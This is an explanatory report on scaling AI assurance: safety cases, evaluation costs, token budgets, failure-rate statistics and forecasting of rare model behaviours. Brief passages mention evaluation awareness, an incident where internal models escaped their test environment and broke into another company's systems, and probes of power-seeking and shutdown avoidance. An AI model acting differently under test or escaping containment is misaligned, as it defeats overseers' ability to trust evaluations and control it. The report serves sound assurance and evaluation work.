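# Scaling AI assurance methods to larger models, datasets and deployments

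## What AI assurance is and what changes when models grow

AI assurance means producing and checking evidence that an AI system has a claimed property, such as that a diagnostic tool misses few tumours or that a chatbot keeps its users' data private. The term comes from accountancy. Developers assure their own systems, companies assure systems they adopt, and some outside firms sell assurance as a service. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, a relatively small portion of which are third-party assurers.

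Many assurance methods are first developed on small models, which are easier to train, run and analyze, but people most want assurance about large systems. Scaling up a method can mean handling a larger model, a larger training dataset, or a deployment that produces more activity in a day than the method's inventors ever tested. A method that handles one of these may not handle the others.

### Claim, evidence and argument

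The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance as "measuring, evaluating and communicating" the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means gathering data on how a system functions. Evaluating means judging its risks and effects, for instance against a benchmark from a technical standard. Communicating covers anything from an internal dashboard to a public certificate. The guide also ties assurance to "verifiable claims", which are the practical place to start because assurers need a definite claim to know what to measure.

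Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, put more weight on how a system was developed. They adopt a definition of assurance that covers the techniques, activities and processes "used to evaluate and assure expected properties" of AI systems throughout their lifecycle. In their usage, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find where the system breaks the rules. Assurance includes this work but also examines the process behind the outcomes, can begin during design, and aims at improvement. They tried their procedure, which combines interviews with a rubric of good practice, on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-assistance tool in a public agency, and found early signs that it catches problems specific to each system. These terms are not settled. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*,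 use "auditing" for work that also covers a developer's internal processes and continues after release.

Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent destroys user data without permission in fewer than one session in a million. A coding agent is an AI model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model the tools, memory and instructions to read files, run commands and change programs. A session is one stretch of work for one user. The developer's evidence is 100,000 test sessions in which no data disappeared.

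To connect that evidence to the claim, the developer still has to argue that the agent tested is the one customers use, that the test sessions resemble real work, that whoever checked them would have noticed a destroyed file, and that 100,000 sessions are enough. The agent can also change after testing. Brundage and colleagues describe "configuration drift", in which the underlying model stays the same but someone enables a new tool, relaxes a filter or changes the routing between models. They warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

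Engineers in older safety-critical industries write such reasoning down as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition from that field, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers have adopted the term but left out much of the substance. One of their examples is a sketch by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute in which the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They also object to safety cases that consist of tests on a finished model. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of its safety case.

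People disagree about how much of this structure helps. Feakins and colleagues discuss a critic, Greenblatt, who would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. But the argument connecting test results to the claim, whatever one calls it, still needs attention at larger scale, because growth can break one of its steps even if the results remain accurate.

The developer states a rate and does not promise that the agent will never destroy anything. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that assurances about generative AI's results can only be probabilistic because its foundation is statistical. How much confidence is enough depends on how bad a failure would be and how likely a person is to spot trouble and step in. An agent that could delete a database while its user is asleep calls for high confidence, because the damage would be serious and the user would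 be unlikely to notice in time.

Greater confidence also takes more work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a review that takes a few weeks and mostly uses a model's ordinary external interface to continuous verification that could catch a developer trying to deceive its auditors. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

### Counting the computation

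A language model is in effect an enormous formula whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are typically short words or pieces of words. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Inference is the use of the trained model. The computation for both is commonly measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single multiplication or addition.

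Two approximations are good enough for most cost estimates. Let N be the number of parameters the model uses for each token (some designs activate only part of the network at a time) and D the number of tokens in training. Then:

- processing one token takes about 2N FLOPs;
- training takes about 6ND FLOPs.

*CWM* (2025), a paper on an openly released model for code, gives the short derivation. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one incoming value and the product is added to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N in total. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change with each parameter and with each value that entered a layer. Each of these two calculations is about as large as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. Later work such as *Compute-Constrained Data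 Selection* (2024) takes its method of counting operations from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, which studies how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and computation grow.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, requires 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs. This also matches six times the product of parameters and tokens, which is 7.52 × 10²². The example is reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

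The approximations leave out most of the compute used for attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. This compute grows with the length of the text. *CWM* gives it as 6SdL FLOPs per token during training, where S is the length of the text in tokens, d the width of the network and L its number of layers. The forward pass accounts for a third of this, 2SdL. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 10,240, a plausible shape, attention adds about 8% to the 2N estimate when the text is 10,000 tokens long and doubles it at around 120,000 tokens. Agents work through long texts, so 2N can greatly underestimate the compute they use, though designs that reduce the compute for attention narrow the gap. A price in dollars is therefore a useful addition to the FLOP count.

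### The coding agent in numbers

The developer of the coding agent has a large version and a small one. The claim is about the large version, which is the product. The developer can afford to try out assurance methods on the small version. All figures are fictional and illustrative.

| | Small version | Large version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token (N) | 1 billion | 100 billion | 100 |
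| Training tokens (D) | 20 billion | 15 trillion | 750 |
| FLOPs to process one token (2N) | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 100 |
| FLOPs to train (6ND) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 75,000 |
| Price of one session | $0.001 | $10 | 10,000 |

A session with the large version runs to 1 million tokens, and customers start 10 million sessions a day. The difference in parameters accounts for only part of the difference in price per session between the large and small versions. At the same price per FLOP, the remaining factor of 100 would have to come from shorter sessions on the small version, about 10,000 tokens each. The large version's training compute is just under 10²⁵ FLOPs, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, as set out in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

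The growth in computation shown in the last column depends on what a method has to process. Computation grows 100-fold for a method that processes a fixed number of tokens, 10,000-fold for one that runs whole sessions, and 75,000-fold for one that retrains the model from scratch. A method that compares every training document with every other would need more than 560,000 times as many comparisons, assuming documents of the same average length, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the dataset's size. So knowing that a technique works at a billion parameters is little help in estimating how much computation it needs at a hundred billion, unless we also know which of these things it does.

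Deployment is another, separate dimension. Ten million sessions a day, at 1 million tokens each, take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so serving customers uses as much computation in four and a half days as all of training did. The sessions cost $100 million a day. Even if the claim is true, a user's data could disappear in almost ten sessions a day. The one-in-a-million limit is worth asking for because use has grown. At 1,000 sessions a day, the same failure rate would allow about one such loss every 2.7 years, and the developer might reasonably have settled for a weaker claim.

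### Four ways to fail at scale

A method that worked at small scale can fail at large scale because it becomes too expensive, it needs too many observations, its score no longer means the same thing, or nobody can supply the ground truth any more (the correct answer that a score or a scorer has to match). Distinguishing these problems is useful because fixing one can cause another. For example, a developer who cannot pay people to check test sessions may use a judge model, a model that grades another model's outputs, which costs less but makes the verdicts a second model's guesses.

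Cost is the most visible of the four problems and in some ways the least troubling. Ten thousand test sessions cost $10 with the small version and $100,000 with the large one. The developer can predict this increase, and either more money or a cheaper procedure will solve the problem, provided that the cheaper procedure still measures the same thing.

The number of observations needed depends on the limit in the claim and hardly at all on the size of the model. An agent that destroys data once in 100,000 sessions, ten times as often as the claim allows, still has a better than one-in-three chance of completing 100,000 test sessions without destroying any. Testing the small version instead would not solve this. The same 100,000 sessions would cost only $100, but they would be evidence about the wrong system.

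A score can also stop measuring what it used to measure while remaining affordable to produce in any quantity. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) gives a clear example in which the model stayed the same. Eight setups of OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, with accuracy between 68.2% and 70.3% against labels from human coders. Yorke then applied one hypothetical rule to all eight, which sent an answer to a human reviewer if the probability extracted from the model's output fell below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9% of answers in one setup and 41.0% in another, partly because some setups produce reasoning or free text before the answer, so the extracted probability may belong to a word that comes before the final label. If a change of prompt or output format can do this, a threshold tuned on a small version of a system deserves little trust on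 a larger one until it is retuned. Larger models may also have evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, in which case good behaviour in a test may no longer predict good behaviour outside it.

People can no longer establish ground truth when the work becomes too long or too difficult for them to check. To decide whether a deletion had the user's permission, a reviewer might read a 10,000-token session in half an hour, but a million-token session would take more than a working week. Evaluators have already reached this limit. In the summer of 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that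 the incident was so large that the investigators had to delegate substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Asking several models and trusting the answers they agree on only partly solves the problem. In Yorke's data, keeping only the questions on which all eight setups agreed raised the main setup's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, but about one unanimous answer in five still differed from the human coders' label. This happened on 191 of the 1,199 questions with complete results. The eight setups were variants of a single model, and a more varied panel might share fewer mistakes. But finding the shared mistakes required human labels, which the developer would not have for the million-token sessions.

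## Pricing repeated tests

The price of testing an agent is mostly a product of a few ordinary numbers. Call each complete attempt at a task, with all its steps and tool calls, a rollout, and each saved version of the model from some point in its training a checkpoint. Then:

**cost = tasks × reruns × scaffolds × checkpoints × tokens per rollout × price per token, plus grading**

A session of 1 million tokens with the large version of the coding agent costs $10. If the developer has 500 test tasks, running each of them once costs $5,000. But an agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so the developer runs each task 8 times. The developer also tests the agent in the 3 scaffolds that customers use, and at 10 training checkpoints to find out when a bad habit appeared. These 120,000 rollouts cost $1.2 million before grading, compared with $120 for the same tests on the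 small version.

| Factor | In the example | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | breadth and precision of the claim |
| Reruns | 8 | how erratic the agent is |
| Scaffolds | 3 | ways in which customers can use the model |
| Checkpoints | 10 | number of releases and training snapshots |
| Tokens per rollout | 1 million | length of the task |
| Price per token | $0.00001 | size of the model |

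The price per token rises roughly in proportion to model size, and the number of tokens rises with task length. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it, for 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises. Tokens grow as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long takes an agent about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. That is steeper than the fitted exponent, which implies at most a 60-fold increase from a minute to an hour, so the rule is only good for a rough first guess.

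Testing one release in 3 scaffolds with 8 attempts per task costs $120,000, so a company that updates its agent every month would pay $1.44 million a year to test every release. Skipping a month is risky because the agent's configuration may have drifted from the one last tested.

Grading may cost almost nothing, as when a program checks whether a file still exists, or more than the rest of the testing. A judge model that reads every session in full, at the same price per token, would double the bill to $2.4 million. Human reviewers reading at the pace assumed earlier (half an hour per 10,000 tokens) would need 6 million hours for the 120,000 sessions, or about 3,000 years of full-time work.

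### Bills so far

Few of these factors mattered before agents. HELM, a test suite that Stanford researchers released in 2022, tested 30 language models on 42 scenarios in which a model reads a text and writes an answer. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which collects published evaluation costs, puts the total at roughly $100,000. Testing a model behind a paid interface cost from $85 to $10,926, with the highest cost for a model with 178 billion parameters.

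Agents changed the cost of a single test. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on 9 models across 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They paid about $40,000 for 21,730 rollouts, an average of $1.84 each. Testing a model cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, where agents navigate live websites. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1, then one of the strongest models, out of the Online Mind2Web tests because they estimated that running it would cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on all the other tests.

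That $40,000 paid for a single attempt at each task. Hugging Face gives the example of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark on which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all 8 runs. If the agent had the same 60% chance on every task, it would succeed all 8 times on fewer than 2% of them. So it must succeed almost every time on some tasks and only some of the time on others, and one attempt per task can't show which tasks those are. Running each combination of model and benchmark in HAL 8 times would cost about $320,000. Princeton University's *HAL*, the live version of the leaderboard, had grown to 26,597 rollouts by April 2026. Its team has since stopped adding new models to work on measuring reliability.

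The choice of scaffold can affect the cost of a test as much as the choice of model. On Online Mind2Web, one scaffold with GPT-5 scored 42% for $171, while another with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% for $1,577. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this ninefold difference in cost to the scaffold, but the two runs also used different models with different prices. A $22,000 comparison by Exgentic, cited by Hugging Face, provides better evidence. It found that costs varied 33-fold between agent configurations on identical tasks.

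Grading a test can cost more than running it. PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a judge model checks the results against 8,316 criteria. The whole procedure costs about $9,500 per agent, including about $8,000 for attempts by an agent built on OpenAI's o1 and $1,320 for grading by the cheaper o3-mini. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, about twice as much as the attempts. Cheap automatic grading can be inaccurate, however. On one HAL benchmark for reproducing research code, the best agent scored 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% after people corrected grading errors by hand.

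The formula also leaves out machine time and mistakes. A single pass of MLE-Bench, in which agents train models for 75 data-science competitions, costs roughly $5,500, including $2,700 to rent graphics processors. A sensible budget also includes money for repeating some of the work. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard all their results from one customer-service scaffold because they discovered, after they had paid for the runs, that its prompt contained questions from the benchmark.

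Testing a model's checkpoints can take more computation than training the model. The research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of 16 language models, with 154 checkpoints of each so that others could study how models change during training. That makes 2,464 checkpoints to test, and Hugging Face quotes a remark by Perlitz and colleagues that evaluating checkpoints may cost more than pretraining did. By the approximations in the previous section, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND FLOPs and running it on E test tokens takes 2NE. Testing therefore takes more computation than training once E, added up over all checkpoints, is more than three times D, whatever the model's size. With 154 checkpoints, a test suite with about 2% as many tokens as the training data would use as much computation as the training run if it were run at every checkpoint.

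The developer of the coding agent is far from this point. The $1.2 million grid uses about 0.3% of the computation that went into training the large version. For the small version, which had much less training data, the same grid uses 2% of the training computation. Relative to training, testing therefore looks more expensive to people who work with small models than to the companies that train the largest ones, even though those companies pay far more for it.

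### When more tokens keep helping

The tester usually limits the number of tokens per rollout. Until recently this limit mattered little, because most agents got stuck long before they reached it. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that this had changed for hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical evaluations allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

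Success in these tests grows roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so every doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. Each doubling costs as much as all the spending before it, and as long as this pattern holds, there is no natural point at which to stop. If the score is still rising when the tester stops, it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

The token limit can greatly change the estimate of a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds four times out of five. For the strongest models on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also appears faster at the higher limit, where the trend for models released over the preceding year is about 60% steeper.

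Individual attempts remain affordable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. At the coding agent's flat price, 50 million tokens would cost $500. AISI's runs are cheaper partly because many end early, and probably also because an agent resends its whole history at every step and providers tend to charge less for repeated text. But at the flat price, the developer's 120,000 rollouts could cost up to $60 million.

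The benefit of extra tokens depends heavily on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks, with 10 attempts per task. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback after each answer on whether it was correct. The last column of the table divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two limits to make the rows easier to compare.

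| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
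| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench probably has more left to gain than it seems, because its budget grew only a little and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores level off, at least with this scaffold. The figures are rough because FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, and the margins of error on the two largest gains, 11.0 and 10.4 points, are nearly as large as the gains.

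Other researchers have found that extra tokens help little or even make results worse. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that most agents improved at first, then levelled off or got worse. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied an agent whose job was to improve another model. On school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder problems, additional tokens refined the agent's original strategy but did not lead it to a better one.

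Part of this disagreement comes from different ways of counting successes. McFadyen and colleagues treat a task as solved once the model gives a correct answer, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one, so their curves cannot fall. When they counted only the first or only the last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* forced each agent to keep working until it had used up its budget, which gave it more opportunity to undo correct work. Counting any correct answer suits a claim about what an attacker could achieve, since an attacker can often check whether a break-in has worked. The stricter count is more suitable for a customer who receives one final answer.

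The benefit can also differ between attack and defence. *Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026), a study of security agents, found that success on the hacking benchmark Cybench rose with the dollar budget, but more expensive runs did not reliably score higher on a defensive benchmark. The study also uses a method that saves money: testers run an agent at only the largest budget, then use the log to work out what it had achieved at each lower limit. This works as long as the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit.

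Testers still have to choose the largest budget. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to attempts that fail anyway. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point. That is a reasonable way to estimate what a capability costs to use, but a poor way to show that a model lacks it. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, each success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the lower limit and 167 million at the higher one. Someone minimising cost per success would choose the lower limit and miss most of what the model can do. AISI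 is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether more computation still lets a model complete new tasks.

Test length is easier to choose for the coding agent's claim. The claim is about sessions as customers run them, which last about 1 million tokens, so the tests should be that long too. If customers start leaving the agent to work overnight, the developer will need longer tests.

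### Cheaper capabilities, costly new models

Falling prices may not make repeated tests cheap. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk given when reasoning models were less than a year old, Cottier says that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. But models also do better when more is spent on running them, so a thorough and timely evaluation of the newest capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year. Cottier worries that if nobody pays for this, people will have no warning before a capability that is expensive to demonstrate today soon becomes cheap for everyone to use.

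Later work narrows the range. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that across five benchmarks, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, running the $1.2 million grid a year from now would cost about $92,000.

This saving comes mostly from switching to a newer model that scores as well for less money, which isn't an option for someone who needs evidence about one particular model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices to separate the effect of switching from price cuts on the same model. The price of the same model fell by only 0.10 log points a year, or roughly 10%, which would reduce the $1.2 million to about $1.09 million. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's o3, whose price dropped by 80% after its release. After adjustment for the quality of the models on sale,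 prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. This adjusted figure is much smaller than Roodman's, and it changes by 0.49 log points a year if benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data are excluded, so no single rate is very reliable.

Zhu's most useful result for testers is that the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than tokens got cheaper. A developer who budgets for next year's tests by reducing this year's bill in line with token prices will probably run out of money.

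### Outside testers

People outside the large companies reach these limits first. Hugging Face estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each, a normal amount for a publishable study, would cost more than $150,000. Some of this cost is avoidable, because laboratories, academics and auditors often pay separately for nearly the same rollouts. Sharing full logs would reduce the duplication, but it is not yet standard practice. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate research and found that only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

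Limited time and access also make repeated tests difficult. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, some testers describe getting days with a new model before its release when they used to get weeks. Researchers often share a single access point with other testers, and its request limit keeps them from running a large evaluation. Whatever its budget, an outside team limited to 1 million tokens a minute would need 83 days of continuous running to repeat the coding agent's full grid of 120,000 sessions. In ten days, it would finish 12% of them.

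Good tasks are expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular security benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At that price, 20 tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million, excluding the cost of running them.

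Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side." Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten working days of API access, with the model's reasoning visible, under an unpaid agreement. It ran three tests: an open-ended research task, a competition to speed up the training of a small language model, and a set of conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That may well be right, but most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Anthropic had stopped running many of its own automated tests of AI research ability because recent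 models had beaten the best human scores on them.

More days would not always have helped. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It would have needed to develop harder tasks. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) again had ten working days and used five tests. Timing also matters. In November, METR (2026) published observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 that date from 23 September and concern a snapshot it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". If Anthropic kept training the model after that, customers received another checkpoint that nobody outside the company had time to test.

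Evaluators can get deeper access, but other people may not get to see what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR far more internal information than it had for any of these short evaluations. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

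## Deciding how many tests a claim about failure rates needs

The developer of the coding agent has 100,000 test sessions in which no data disappeared, and wants to claim that the agent destroys data in fewer than one session in a million. Suppose that each session independently destroys data with probability p. Then the probability that none of n sessions destroys data is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−pn).

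A long clean run is evidence against any failure rate that would rarely have allowed it. By convention, testers rule out the rates that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. Since e^(−pn) falls to 0.05 when pn reaches 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20), the highest rate they cannot rule out is

**p ≈ 3/n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 100,000 clean sessions only rule out failure rates above one in 33,000, which is 30 times too weak for the claim. The developer needs 3 million clean sessions, which would cost $3,000 with the small version and $30 million with the large version that the claim is about.

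The 5% is the chance that an agent with a failure rate of exactly one in a million sessions would pass the test. Passing doesn't mean the claim has a 95% chance of being true, because that also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. Reducing the 5% to 1% requires 4.6 million sessions without a failure.

The developer can still support the claim if one file is lost, but this requires a longer test. The table shows how many sessions the test needs for each number of lost files, assuming the developer fixes its length in advance.

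| Sessions with data loss | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Sessions needed | Cost, large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million | $30 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million | $47 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million | $63 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million | $105 million |

An agent that meets the claim can easily fail the shortest of these tests, so a developer who plans only for that test is relying on the agent being much safer than the claim requires. If the agent destroys data once in 2 million sessions, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million sessions without a loss. At one in 10 million the chance is 74%, and it reaches 95% only at about one in 58 million.

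Patching the agent after a failure and restarting the test gives a bad agent another 5% chance of passing by luck. Over five starts, its chance of passing rises to 23%. The patch may also have introduced a new fault, so failure-free sessions from before the patch are weak evidence about the agent that customers will get.

### Aircraft and driverless cars

Aviation engineers faced the same arithmetic problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight, and it is difficult to show that a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the requirement is reasonable, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

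In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures, so a tester with one such computer would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 computers, the average wait would still be about 114 years, and Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

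Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. There are about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

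AI developers have a big advantage over aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so their testing is limited by money rather than time. Customers of the coding agent start 3 million sessions about every seven hours, so there would be enough sessions to test the claim soon after release. But any data lost by then would be the customers', and someone would still have to notice the losses.

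Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Reliability growth models estimate the reliability of a repaired program by extrapolating from the failures engineers have already found and fixed. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. According to the model, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of testing a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and the 130th failure. Over the same period, the total testing time rose from 22 times the current estimate to 70 times. Frequent faults show up early, so the ones that remain are rare and each fix improves the program less. In data from some large systems,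 about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

Computers have become much cheaper since then. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing, but they say other doubts then matter more, such as whether to trust the test software and the "oracle", the part that decides whether an output is correct. For the coding agent, if the check for lost data detects only half of all losses, the developer needs 6 million clean sessions instead of 3 million. A tester can estimate that share by planting known faults, which a later section covers. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although others often credit them with one. In their view, the limit depends on the claim, the confidence required and how much testing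 someone can pay for.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

The rule of three treats every clean session alike. But some sessions come much closer to failure than others, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures from a much smaller sample. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw m prompts at random from the kind the model will receive in use.
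2. For each prompt, estimate p, the probability that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line between them and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score at that point back into a probability. This is the forecast for the most dangerous of n prompts.

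The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values approaches one of three distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores behave this way, and support the assumption with an analogy to how a model's error falls during training and with data that mostly fit.

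The line means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has p = 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third at each step, the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts has a probability of about 0.2%, and the most dangerous of a million about 6.5%. Testers can therefore use a thousand prompts, none of which caused trouble more than once in several thousand tries, to predict that a larger set would contain one that causes it regularly.

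To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model without safety training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, such as how to make chlorine gas. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more, and compared the forecasts with the measured values. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table converts their average errors from powers of ten into factors.

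| What they forecast | Typical error, top-ten method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any single prompt | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output overall | 19-fold | 330-fold |

Most of these probabilities are tiny, so even with a 47-fold error, the average error in the probability itself stayed below 0.02. Larger samples improved the forecasts. When 900 prompts were used to forecast 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time with the top-ten method and 72% with the bell curve, which matters because a forecast that is too low is falsely reassuring.

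The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that give a model a role, such as health assistant) and gave the model multiple-choice questions on seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts using the bell curve. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to how it acts when it has tools.

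These forecasts reached at most about three orders of magnitude, because checking a longer one would mean running all the prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries but haven't shown that it does. Each forecast is fitted to only ten points, so it depends heavily on which prompts were sampled, and the method doesn't yet provide error bars.

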